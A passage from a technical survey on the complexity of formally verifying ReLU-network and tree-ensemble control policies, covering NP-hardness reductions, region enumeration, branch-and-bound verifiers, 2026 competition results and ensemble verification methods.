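which is 0 up to x = ½ and rises to 1 at x = 1. The literal "not X" is its mirror image, so at x = ½ both are 0. Each clause adds up its literals and caps the sum at 1, and the output M is the total over the clauses. At any input, M is at most the number of clauses satisfied by the assignment obtained by rounding that input.

If the formula is satisfiable, M reaches k, and otherwise M is at most k - 1 everywhere. The permitted action can therefore have a constant score of k - ½, which leaves a margin of ½ on each side. In the example, M is 3 at (1, 0, 0) and 2.6 at (0.9, 0.1, 0), both above the threshold of 2.5, so the violations fill a region with positive volume. This construction needs a second hidden layer and a total of 4d + 2k + 1 units.

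Restricting the weights doesn't make the problem easy either. Sälzer and Lange choose any positive rational numbers p and q and allow only -p, 0 and q as weights and constants. The check remains NP-hard, with eight layers and two inputs per variable. The values for true and false change to suit the weights. Their gadget computes

> q - p max(0, qx) - p max(0, -px),

which is zero only at x = 1/p and x = -q/p². With p = 2 and q = ½, for instance, true is ½ and false is -⅛. Rounding a policy's weights to a few permitted values therefore does not guarantee an easy check.

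The problem also stays hard when each ReLU unit has only one input with a non-zero weight. In that version the clauses need no ReLU units, because requiring a clause's literals to add up to at least 1 is already a linear inequality on the outputs. The ReLU units are needed only to force the inputs to be 0 or 1.

### Hardness in every region

In their 2024 paper on injectivity and surjectivity, Froese and colleagues remove the dependence on the region. They study two-layer positivity, which asks whether a network with one hidden layer, one output and no bias terms has a positive output for some input. They prove that this problem is NP-complete by reduction from Positive Cut, which asks whether the vertices of a graph with positive or negative integer edge weights can be split into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight.

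The network has one input per vertex and two ReLU units per edge:

> φ(x) = Σ over edges {i, j} of w_ij × [max(0, xᵢ - xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ - xᵢ)]

The bracket is the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. If x is 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for the others, φ(x) is the weight of that split. For any x, φ(x) is the sum of the gaps between neighbouring coordinates in sorted order, each multiplied by the weight of the split at that gap. So if φ(x) is positive, at least one of those splits has positive weight, and the corresponding 0/1 input also makes φ positive.

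Consider a triangle with weights w₁₂ = 3, w₁₃ = -1 and w₂₃ = -1. At x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4), the output is 3 × 0.7 - 0.5 - 0.2 = 1.4. The sorted values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The gap of 0.2 separates vertex 2 from the others, and the gap of 0.5 separates vertex 1 from the others. Both splits have weight 2, so multiplying each gap by its split's weight and adding gives the same output, 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4.

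Because the network has no constants, halving the input halves the output. So if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding constants to the units shifts this behavior from the origin to any chosen state. Froese and colleagues conclude that the check is hard in the worst case for any fixed region that contains a ball, however small, and for any threshold on the output.

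The construction relies on every unit switching at the same state, in the middle of the region. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce this alignment, but Soltanalian's result on random noise shows that worst-case hardness doesn't depend on it.

Froese and colleagues describe hardness with one hidden layer and one output as previously open. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network seems to establish it already for the unit box, since y never exceeds d/2 there, so y = d/2 is equivalent to y ≥ d/2. Froese and colleagues' result adds that the hardness doesn't depend on the input region.

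### NP-complete or coNP-complete

Deciding whether the region contains a violation is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is free of violations is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues have a theorem with "coNP-complete" in its title and "NP-complete" in its statement, because the title refers to proving that two networks always choose the same class, and the statement refers to finding an input where they differ.

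To prove "no violation" for a network, a table like the one for the eight-leaf tree would have one row per activation pattern. Each row is short, since a linear program with no solution always has a short proof that it has none, but there can be 2^m rows. Practical verifiers try to rule out many patterns at once.

### Counting violations

The same constructions explain why counting a network's violations is #P-hard. Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network has exactly one violating input for each assignment that satisfies the 3SAT formula, so counting its violations means counting those assignments, which is a standard #P-complete problem.

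Isolated points have no volume, so proving that the share of the region in violation is hard to compute requires a different network. Wurm's construction works if the slope of each literal is a large number K instead of 2, with the literal still capped at 1. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 divides the unit box into 2^d smaller boxes, one for each assignment. A small box consists almost entirely of violations if its assignment satisfies the formula, and contains none otherwise. In the example, five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the share approaches ⅝ as K grows. If K has slightly more than d binary digits, rounding recovers the exact number of satisfying assignments from the share. Computing the share exactly is therefore #P-hard too, although random sampling can estimate it.

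### Other security questions about networks

Wurm classifies related questions about networks by their logical form. A formula made of linear inequalities can describe the complete behaviour of a ReLU network, and its length is proportional to the network's size. A 1985 theorem by Sontag gives an upper bound on the difficulty of a question, based on how often it alternates between "there is" and "for all". The activation-pattern certificate is the simplest case, with a single "there is".

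Several questions turn out to be exactly as hard as proving that a region is free of violations, which makes them coNP-complete:

- whether the output is independent of certain secret inputs
- whether a score never falls when a given input rises
- whether changing a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes the decision

Teuber and colleagues also consider whether two networks always choose the same class in a region, which a developer might want to check after pruning a policy. Comparing a network with a tree extracted from it is at least as hard as the one-step check, because the tree may have a single leaf and always take the permitted action. The network and the tree then agree on a region exactly when the network has no violation there.

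Checking for backdoors is harder. A backdoor is a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, that makes the network choose a particular class whatever the rest of the input is. Checking for one means asking whether there is a trigger such that all inputs carrying it lead to that class. Wurm proves that when the trigger's values come from a finite list, this question is complete for the level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy, which orders classes of problems by how many times they alternate between "there is" and "for all". A polynomial number of calls to a complete verifier therefore can't always settle the question unless the hierarchy collapses, which most researchers doubt.

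Uncertainty in the weights changes the problem more fundamentally. Each weight may be slightly off because of a memory fault or imprecise analog hardware, and the question is whether some combination of errors leads to an unsafe output. The formula then multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so it is no longer linear. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for very small errors, and even for networks without ReLU units, which can ordinarily be checked with a single linear program. The proof uses weights that appear in two places in the network, as in convolutional networks. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard when every weight appears only once.

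## Which ReLU networks can still be checked

The networks in the hardness proofs have one input for each variable of a formula or each vertex of a graph, so larger instances have more inputs. A control policy usually has a fixed number of inputs, d, often fewer than 20, and engineers enlarge the network by adding units. If both d and the number of layers are fixed, the one-step check takes time polynomial in the number of units.

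### Counting linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches where its weighted sum is zero. With two inputs this is a line, with three it is a plane, and with d inputs it is a flat surface called a hyperplane. A layer of m units therefore cuts the state space with m hyperplanes, and the network is linear on each of the resulting regions. There are at most

> C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

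regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m units. For fixed d this grows like m^d/d!, which is far slower than the 2^m activation patterns, so most patterns occur at no state at all. Three lines in a plane, for instance, make at most seven regions, although three units have eight patterns.

The table below gives the limit for 100 units and the time needed to solve one linear program per region, assuming a machine that solves 1,000 per second.

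| Inputs | Most regions possible | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 68 minutes |
| 6 | 1.3 billion | 15 days |
| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | about 600 years |

Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds the regions of a network with any number of hidden layers:

1. Start with the whole state space as a single region, and write the input of each first-layer unit as a linear function of the state.
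2. Cut each region along the hyperplanes where the units of the next layer switch.
3. Use a linear program to discard pieces with no volume. For every other piece, work out the linear function that the network computes on it up to the following layer.
4. Repeat until no hidden layers remain.

For the one-step check, the engineer then solves one more linear program for each region. The program searches for a state that is in both that region and the region being checked, and where the forbidden action scores at least as high as every other action.

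Each layer multiplies the number of regions by at most about w^d, where w is the number of units per layer. With h hidden layers, the total time is w^(hd) times a polynomial in the size of the network, so the exponent grows with both the depth and d.

Depth can make a ReLU network hard to check even when it has only one input. The function 2 max(0, x) - 4 max(0, x - ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of linear pieces, so twenty copies in a row have 2²⁰, or about a million, pieces but use only 40 units. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a one-input network's output is ever positive is NP-hard when the depth is unlimited.

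### Why enumeration is close to the best possible

Froese and colleagues prove a W[1]-hardness result, which is evidence that no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of m. They also show how fast the exponent must grow under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

The proof uses a coloured version of the linked-points problem, which is just as hard under the hypothesis. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether one can choose a node of each colour so that all the chosen nodes are linked to one another.

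The network has one hidden layer and only k inputs, one per colour. Each node gets its own integer, and an input selects a node by taking that integer as its value. The integers form a Sidon set, which means that every pair has a different sum. In the set {1, 2, 4, 8}, for example, only 2 and 4 add up to 6. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies a pair of nodes. Because a ReLU unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, a single layer is enough to test whether the pair is linked.

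The network's largest output is k + k(k - 1)/2 if the graph has the required nodes, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For five colours, it is either 15 or at most 14. A verifier that ran in time m^o(d), with an exponent that grows more slowly than d, could tell these cases apart and so solve the graph problem faster than the hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis holds, the running time must therefore be at least m^Ω(d), with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to d.

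Verification remains hard in the worst case even when an approximate answer is enough. Froese and colleagues show that, for networks with one hidden layer, approximating the maximum within any constant factor is NP-hard, and W[1]-hard with respect to the input dimension d.

### Networks with a polynomial guarantee

Ferlez and Shoukry give polynomial-time algorithms for verifying two kinds of ReLU network in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. They let the number of units grow but fix the number of inputs, the number of outputs, the input region and the set of permitted outputs, where the region and the set are both bounded polytopes.

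For a network with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs, the algorithm goes through the regions and, in each one, solves a linear program for each output constraint. Its running time grows at most like m^(d+2)/d! times the time needed to solve one linear program. Each program has d variables and up to one constraint per unit, plus those that define the region. With four inputs, doubling the number of units can multiply the running time by 64, not counting the extra time for larger linear programs.

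The other kind is the two-level lattice network. It computes N linear functions, takes the smallest value within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of these minima. Limiting a steering force z to between -1 and 1 has this form, because the limited force is max(min(z, 1), -1). The order of the N functions can change only where two of them are equal, which gives N(N - 1)/2 hyperplanes. Within each region bounded by these hyperplanes the order is fixed, so the network's output is one of the N functions throughout the region.

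Ferlez and Shoukry tested this algorithm on random lattice networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions. With 64 functions there are 2,016 lines and at most 2,033,137 regions. The measured times grew polynomially, consistent with the theorem.

The guarantee depends on the size of the lattice network, and converting another network into this form can make it much larger. The 40-unit network with a million linear pieces would need a separate linear function for each piece. Ferlez and Shoukry point out this trade-off, which also applies to decision trees.

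Input-convex networks are easy to check only for lower bounds on their output. All their weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a convex function of the input. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*, note that minimizing such a network takes polynomial time. A linear program can replace each unit's output y = max(0, z) with the conditions y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Since no later weight is negative, raising y above max(0, z) never lowers the network's output, so the program finds the true minimum.

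Suppose the pole-balancing policy pushes left when an input-convex score is at most 0 and right otherwise. Checking whether a polytope contains a state where the policy pushes left is quick, because it only requires the minimum of the score. Checking whether it contains one where the policy pushes right requires the maximum, which is NP-hard to find. For example, the graph network from the previous section is input-convex when all its edge weights are positive, and its maximum over the unit box is the weight of the graph's maximum cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

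### How complete verifiers avoid enumeration

Practical verifiers don't list all the regions. They calculate limits on each unit's input and consider separate cases only where those limits leave a unit's state open:

1. **Bound.** Calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit's weighted sum can take in the region.
2. **Fix.** Treat a unit as on if its lowest value is at least 0, and as off if its highest value is at most 0. In both cases, the unit is linear throughout the region.
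3. **Relax.** Enclose every other unit between two linear functions, and calculate a lower bound on the score that the policy must keep above zero.
4. **Branch.** If the bound is positive, report "no violation". If not, try promising states. If none of them is a violation, split the problem into two cases and go back to step 1 for each.

The pole's policy has the score

> g = max(0, θ + ω) - max(0, -θ - ω)

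and pushes right when g is positive. On Q = [0.3, 0.6] × [-0.2, 0.2], the first two steps fix both units, because θ + ω lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The score is then θ + ω, and its minimum of 0.1 rules out a violation without any branching.

On the larger box [0.1, 0.6] × [-0.2, 0.2], the sum z = θ + ω lies between -0.1 and 0.8, so both units can switch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the standard relaxation. The upper line joins the unit's outputs at the two ends of its input range, and the lower line passes through zero with any slope λ between 0 and 1. Here this gives:

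> max(0, z) ≥ λz  
> max(0, -z) ≤ (0.8 - z)/9  
> g ≥ λz - (0.8 - z)/9

The last expression is smallest at z = -0.1, where it equals -0.1 - 0.1λ. It is negative for every slope, so the relaxation can't rule out a violation. But z = -0.1 corresponds to the state (0.1, -0.2). Running the network there gives g = -0.1, so the policy pushes left and the verifier has found a real violation.

Branching helps when the bound is too loose to prove a true property. Suppose the cart ignores any preference for "left" weaker than 0.15, so only states with g ≤ -0.15 are violations. With λ = 1 the bound is -0.2, which is too low to rule out a violation. The verifier can then split the box into the part with z ≥ 0, where g is at least 0, and the part with z ≤ 0, where g is at least -0.1, so neither part contains a violation. One split makes both units linear on each part because both switch at z = 0.

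The slope λ = 0 would have avoided the split, since it gives the exact bound of -0.1. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound.

Bounds can be loose even if no unit switches. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, passes only a lower and an upper limit for each value from one layer to the next, so its bounds ignore how the values depend on each other. On Q, both θ + ω and θ - ω lie between 0.1 and 0.8, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0.2 and 1.6. The sum is 2θ, which lies between 0.6 and 1.2. CROWN, which α-CROWN extends, avoids this error by expressing its bounds as linear functions of the original inputs.

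A verifier can split the problem by considering a ReLU unit's "on" and "off" cases separately or by halving an input's range. Halving every input's range once produces 16 boxes for four inputs but 1,048,576 for 20, so splitting inputs suits networks with few of them. Branching on units produces up to 2^u cases, where u is the number of units that can switch on or off within the region being checked. The value of u may be far smaller than the total number of units, especially if the region is small.

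The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how a network represents it. The pole's two-unit score equals θ + ω everywhere, so a network without ReLU units could compute it, and verifying that network would never require branching. Li and Nguyen's tool Relusplitter creates harder tests for verifiers by rewriting a network into an equivalent one in which more units can switch.

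### Complete and incomplete answers

Interval propagation, CROWN and α-CROWN are incomplete without branching. They return "no violation" if their bounds prove it and "unknown" otherwise. Branch and bound makes a verifier complete, though the verifier still returns no answer if it reaches its time limit.

The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) show how much advanced methods improve on basic ones. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines optimized bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor and solved 3,164 instances (94%). SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for violations and then computes bounds without branching, solved 1,551 (46%).

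| Tool | Violations found | Proofs of no violation |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |

The tools differ mostly in how many proofs they find. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that simple methods find most of the violations that better tools find and far fewer of the proofs.

### What verifiers manage in 2026

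The results depend strongly on the type of network. The table lists seven benchmarks from the competition, with the average time limit per instance and how many instances α,β-CROWN solved.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 300 ReLU units | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve, safety certificates for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | about 90 seconds | 12 of 12 |
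| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 parameters | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing | 4 | 203,000 parameters | 15 minutes | 60 of 60 |
| TLLVerifyBench, two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million parameters | about 10 minutes | 32 of 32 |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 30 | one hidden layer of 128 units | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
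| CIFAR-100, image classification | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |

ACAS Xu is the closest of these to an ordinary control policy. Its networks read five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories. When researchers first verified properties of these networks, some checks took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

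Bounding can answer questions about networks with far too many regions to enumerate. The safeNLP networks, with 30 inputs and 128 units, can have more than 10²⁹ regions, yet two tools answered every question about them within 20 seconds. Each question concerned a box around one sentence and its rewordings, and the developers had trained the networks to resist adversarial changes within such boxes. Both the restriction to boxes and the training probably made the task easier.

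Another benchmark consists of networks much like those in the NP-completeness proof, built from random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 instances, but random formulas of this size can be easy to solve even though the worst case isn't.

α,β-CROWN failed on 209 instances in the main track. Only one of these came from a network with fewer than 20 inputs, an image generator with five inputs and at least 500,000 parameters. Nearly all the others were image classifiers and similar models with hundreds or thousands of inputs.

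Most tools can still fail on a small network. On the quadrotor benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the second-placed tool overall, solved all 80 instances, while two others found eight or nine violations and proved nothing. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and it solved 3,108 instances in the main track.

Competition results are also likely to overstate how well the tools perform, because many of the benchmarks are reused every year and teams can tune their tools to them. The organizers list reducing this tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

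### Training networks that are easier to verify

Training can make a ReLU network easier to verify. Certified training adds a penalty based on bounds such as those from interval propagation, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds narrow. Fewer units can then switch between active and inactive within the input regions being checked, so the verifier needs fewer branches.

The method has a cost in accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers trained this way, which α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 test images each with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the six illustrate the range:

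| Allowed change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proven robust | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Across all six networks, the verifier ran out of time on 5% of the images. These results show that certified training doesn't remove the need for a strong complete verifier. They don't measure how much the training helped, because the comparison includes no conventionally trained network.

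For a control policy, the designer can apply the penalty directly to the regions and forbidden actions that the safety check will later cover. The quadrotor controller in the competition was trained with a related method that uses branch and bound.

### Larger networks and computer memory

Memory can also limit verification, because bound propagation has to store large matrices of coefficients as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of splitting this memory load between two graphics processors.

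One method divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices among processors. This reduced peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes, but the method uses interval bounds for some inner units, and these loosen quickly with depth. In a network with one divided pair of layers, the bounds matched the originals almost exactly. In a network with three divided pairs, they were off by about 750 or more, so they were still valid but too wide to be useful.

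The other method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each matrix when the verifier needs it. The bounds were identical to those from a single processor, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes of the individual units take up most of the memory, and neither method reduces that memory enough.

This work matters for image models. A policy with a few hundred units fits easily on one processor. It is hard to verify because of the number of branches, which extra memory doesn't reduce.

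### Policies with 4 to 20 inputs

The competition results make it reasonable to expect an answer within minutes for a policy with up to about six inputs and a few hundred ReLU units. There is less evidence for policies with seven to 20 inputs, because the aircraft and robot benchmarks in the table stop at six inputs, and safeNLP, with 30, has only one hidden layer. An engineer designing a policy in this range should run a verifier on an early version before settling on the architecture.

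If the verifier times out, the policy may or may not have a violation. Dividing the region into smaller boxes often helps, because fewer units can switch in each box and the verifier can check the boxes in parallel. If that fails, a smaller network or certified training may make the check feasible.

Verifiers have bugs, so "no violation" answers also deserve some scrutiny. Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, the tool in fourth place, and one for α,β-CROWN. Running the same check with two independently written tools is an easy precaution.

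Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so the two can disagree about which action scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. For this reason, the competition puts violations that hold only within an output tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. A designer can guard against such disagreements by requiring the permitted action's score to exceed the others by more than the expected rounding error.

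## Checking an ensemble of trees

A random forest or a set of boosted trees usually predicts better than a single tree. A program can check each tree in time proportional to its size, but the policy depends on the sum of all the trees' scores. Deciding whether that sum selects the forbidden action anywhere in a region is NP-complete, because a state that reaches a given leaf in one tree can't reach some leaves in the others.

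### Why the worst leaves can't simply be added up

Suppose two boosted trees control the pole. Tree 1 outputs -2 if θ ≤ 0.4 and +1 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs +2 if θ ≤ 0.5 and -1 otherwise. The policy adds 0.5 to the sum of the two outputs and pushes right if the total is positive. As before, the policy must not push left in Q, where θ lies between 0.3 and 0.6.

A quick check adds up the lowest output of each tree in Q, which gives -2 - 1 + 0.5 = -2.5. This total is low enough for a violation, but no state reaches it, because tree 1 outputs -2 only when θ is at most 0.4 and tree 2 outputs -1 only when θ is above 0.5.

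| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Values of θ in Q that reach both leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | +2 | 0.3 to 0.4 | +0.5 |
| -2 | -1 | none | (-2.5) |
| +1 | +2 | above 0.4, up to 0.5 | +3.5 |
| +1 | -1 | above 0.5, up to 0.6 | +0.5 |

The lowest total any state can produce is +0.5, so the policy passes and the quick bound of -2.5 was a false alarm. The quick bound is still useful because no state's total can fall below it, so a positive bound proves there is no violation.

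Listing the combinations of leaves works for two trees, but K trees with n leaves each have n^K combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for 100 trees with 32 leaves each.

### One tree per clause

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that the problem is NP-complete by a reduction from 3SAT. The ensemble has one input per variable, and a value above 0.5 means "true". It has one tree per clause. For the clause (not X₁ or not X₂ or X₃) in a formula with k clauses, the tree is:

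The tree checks whether x₁ ≤ 0.5, then whether x₂ ≤ 0.5, then whether x₃ > 0.5. It outputs +1 as soon as one of these conditions holds, and -k if none does.

Each tree has three splits and four leaves, and only the leaf reached when the clause is false has a negative output. If every clause is true, the total is k. If at least one clause is false, the total is at most (k - 1) - k = -1. So if the policy takes the forbidden action whenever the total is positive, it has a violation exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

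For the three-clause formula from the network proof, the ensemble's total is 3 at (1, 0, 0) and -1 at (1, 1, 0). At (½, ½, ½) the total is also -1, because every input counts as false and the first clause fails. The network proof needed extra units to exclude fractional inputs, but the trees' splits already turn every number into "true" or "false".

It is also easier to show that the problem is in NP. The thresholds divide each input's range into finitely many intervals, and the total is the same for all states whose inputs lie in the same intervals. So if a violation exists, there is one whose coordinates are limits of the region, thresholds, or simple numbers just beyond a threshold, and these take little space to write down.

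The problem remains hard even when the arithmetic is inexact. Each satisfying assignment corresponds to a box of violating inputs, with sides of length ½, inside the unit box. No total lies strictly between -1 and k, so small errors in the leaf values don't change the answer.

### Trees of depth two

The clause trees have depth 3. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, state that the problem is NP-complete for trees of depth 2 or more. Shortening the clauses to two literals doesn't directly prove the depth-2 result, because the satisfiability of such formulas can be decided in polynomial time.

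A reduction from MAX-2-SAT proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes an ensemble's output positive, even when each tree has only two splits and three leaves. MAX-2-SAT asks whether some assignment satisfies at least g of a list of two-literal clauses, and it is NP-complete. The ensemble has one tree per clause, which outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of the trees is the number of true clauses, so after subtracting g - ½, the total is positive exactly when at least g clauses are true.

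For example, every assignment satisfies exactly three of the clauses (X or Y), (X or not Y), (not X or Y) and (not X or not Y), so the sum is always 3. The quick bound adds up each tree's highest output, which gives 4, so it raises a false alarm when g = 4.

### Why stumps are easier

A stump tests a single input, so an ensemble of stumps never combines two inputs in one tree. Grouping the stumps by input turns the total into a sum of separate functions:

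> F(s) = g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂) + … + g_d(s_d)

Each function is constant between neighbouring thresholds. In a box, the value of one input doesn't restrict the others, so the program can find the lowest value of each function separately and add these values. Both trees in the pole example are stumps on θ. Their sum, including the constant, is +0.5, then +3.5, then +0.5 again as θ rises through Q, so the minimum is +0.5. With T stumps, the slowest step is sorting the thresholds, which takes time proportional to T log T.

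Wang and colleagues study how the answer depends on the shape of the region. They look at three ways to limit how far a state may move from its starting point:

| Model | Each input may change by up to ε | At most k inputs may change, by any amount | The changes together may use up a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | linear | linear | linear |
| Ensemble of stumps | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
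| Ensemble of deeper trees | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last column covers limits on any ℓp distance with 0 < p < ∞, including the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1) and straight-line distance (ℓ2).

The middle column covers questions about broken sensors, such as whether any two failures together could change the action. For stumps, the program calculates how far changing each input alone can lower the total, then adds up the k largest drops.

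When the inputs share a budget, raising one leaves less for the others, and the problem becomes Knapsack, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of items weighs at most C in total and is worth at least D. In the translation, each item has one input, which starts at 0, and one stump, which lowers the score by the item's value once the input reaches the item's weight. The score starts at D, the inputs may rise by at most C in total, and the policy takes the forbidden action when the score is 0 or less. For example, suppose the items weigh 3, 4 and 5 and are worth 4, 5 and 6. With C = 7 and D = 9, raising the first two inputs to 3 and 4 uses the whole budget and lowers the score to 0, which is a violation. If D were 10, no allowed change to the inputs would cause a violation.

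The states whose inputs are nonnegative and sum to at most C form a polytope with only d + 1 inequalities, so checking a policy made of an ensemble of stumps over a polytope is NP-complete. For a single tree, a polytope adds only one linear program per leaf.

A third action also makes the problem hard, even on a box. Suppose the forbidden action always scores 0, a second action scores the total weight of the chosen items minus the capacity C, and a third scores the target value D minus their total value. The forbidden action has the highest score, with ties counted as violations, exactly when the chosen items solve the Knapsack problem. The polynomial-time method for stumps therefore covers policies with two actions. With more actions, it can still prove there is no violation if one permitted action outscores the forbidden one everywhere in the region.

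Knapsack is hard only when the numbers have many digits. Wang and colleagues use this fact in an incomplete verifier, which divides the budget into small steps and goes through the inputs one by one, recording the lowest possible score for each amount of budget used so far. It rounds conservatively, so a "no violation" answer is still a proof.

### Combinations of leaves as cliques

For deeper trees, the verifier has to determine which combinations of leaves a state can reach. Chen and colleagues express this as a graph problem. Every leaf whose box overlaps the region becomes a node, and two nodes are linked if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so they are never linked. A clique is a set of nodes all linked to one another, so a clique of K nodes contains one leaf from each of the K trees.

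Every such clique corresponds to a combination that some state reaches, because if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share a point. For a single input, each box is an interval (l, r]. The interval with the largest lower limit overlaps all the others, so every upper limit is above that lower limit. The smallest upper limit therefore lies in all the intervals. Taking the smallest upper limit for each input gives a state that lies in every box.

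Shapes other than axis-aligned boxes can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point. For example, three thin strips along the sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners, but no point lies in all three. The leaves of oblique trees can overlap this way, so the clique method doesn't work for ensembles of them.

The one-step check now asks whether the graph has a K-clique whose leaves add up to a forbidden total. Chen and colleagues bound the time for an exact answer by

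> min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)}

for K trees with at most n leaves each and d inputs. The first term comes from trying every combination. The second comes from a theorem that a graph formed by m overlapping boxes in d dimensions has at most about (2m)^d maximal cliques, with m = Kn here. For a fixed number of inputs, the second term is polynomial in the size of the ensemble.

A polynomial bound can still be impractical. With K = 100, n = 32 and d = 4, the second term is 6,400⁴, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁵ steps, which would take more than five years at ten million steps per second.

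Counting thresholds gives a better estimate for a particular model. The 100 trees have at most 3,100 splits. If these are spread evenly over the four inputs, each input has 775 thresholds, which divide the state space into 776⁴ cells, or about 3.6 × 10¹¹. The total is constant within each cell, so one evaluation per cell is enough. Checking every cell takes about ten hours at the same speed. Checking a small region requires only the thresholds inside it. If there are 77 per input, the region has 37 million cells, which take four seconds to check.

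The number of inputs, d, probably has to stay in the exponent, as it does for networks, and the evidence is again a reduction from the coloured linked-points problem. Each colour gets one input, and the whole number nearest to that input's value selects a node of that colour. Each unlinked pair of nodes of different colours gets a tree with four splits, which outputs -1 if the inputs select both nodes and 0 otherwise. The total is 0 exactly when all the selected nodes are linked to each other. The ensemble has one input per colour, and the number of trees is at most the square of the number of nodes. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than d would therefore contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

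### How solvers search the combinations

Practical solvers avoid listing every combination or grid cell. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the problem into a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each distinct split gets a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the state reaches it. The constraints have three parts:

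1. The leaf variables of each tree add up to 1.
2. Each leaf variable agrees with the splits on the path to that leaf.
3. Splits on the same input are in a consistent order, so that "θ ≤ 0.4" can't be true while "θ ≤ 0.5" is false.

For the pole, let p stand for "θ ≤ 0.4" and q for "θ ≤ 0.5". The total simplifies to 0.5 - 3p + 3q. The ordering constraint is p ≤ q, so the total is at least 0.5. Without this constraint, the solver could set p = 1 and q = 0, which gives the false alarm of -2.5.

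A solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program. This gives the right answer in the pole example, but not in general. For the four two-literal clauses, setting both splits to ½ lets every tree output 1, for a sum of 4, although no real state gives a sum above 3. The solver then has to branch, fixing one split as true in one case and false in the other, much as a network verifier does with ReLU units.

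The same program can handle more than two actions with one extra inequality for each permitted action, because the forbidden action must score at least as high as every permitted action at the same state. Other verifiers give a similar encoding to an SMT solver, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with arithmetic.

Chen and colleagues instead improve the quick bound in stages. Their multi-level method merges the trees in groups of two to four, lists the combinations within each group that a state can reach, and adds up the worst output of each group. It then merges the groups into larger ones until a single group gives the exact answer. The user can stop at any level and still have a valid bound. Merging the pole's two trees gives +0.5 in one step. The four clause trees are harder. Any three of them can be true together, so the bound stays at 4 until all four are in one group.

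*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) identifies three weaknesses in this method. It takes very few steps, and each one needs far more computation than the last, so it often stalls early. Much of its work goes into combinations that don't affect the bound. It also can't produce a concrete state unless it finishes.

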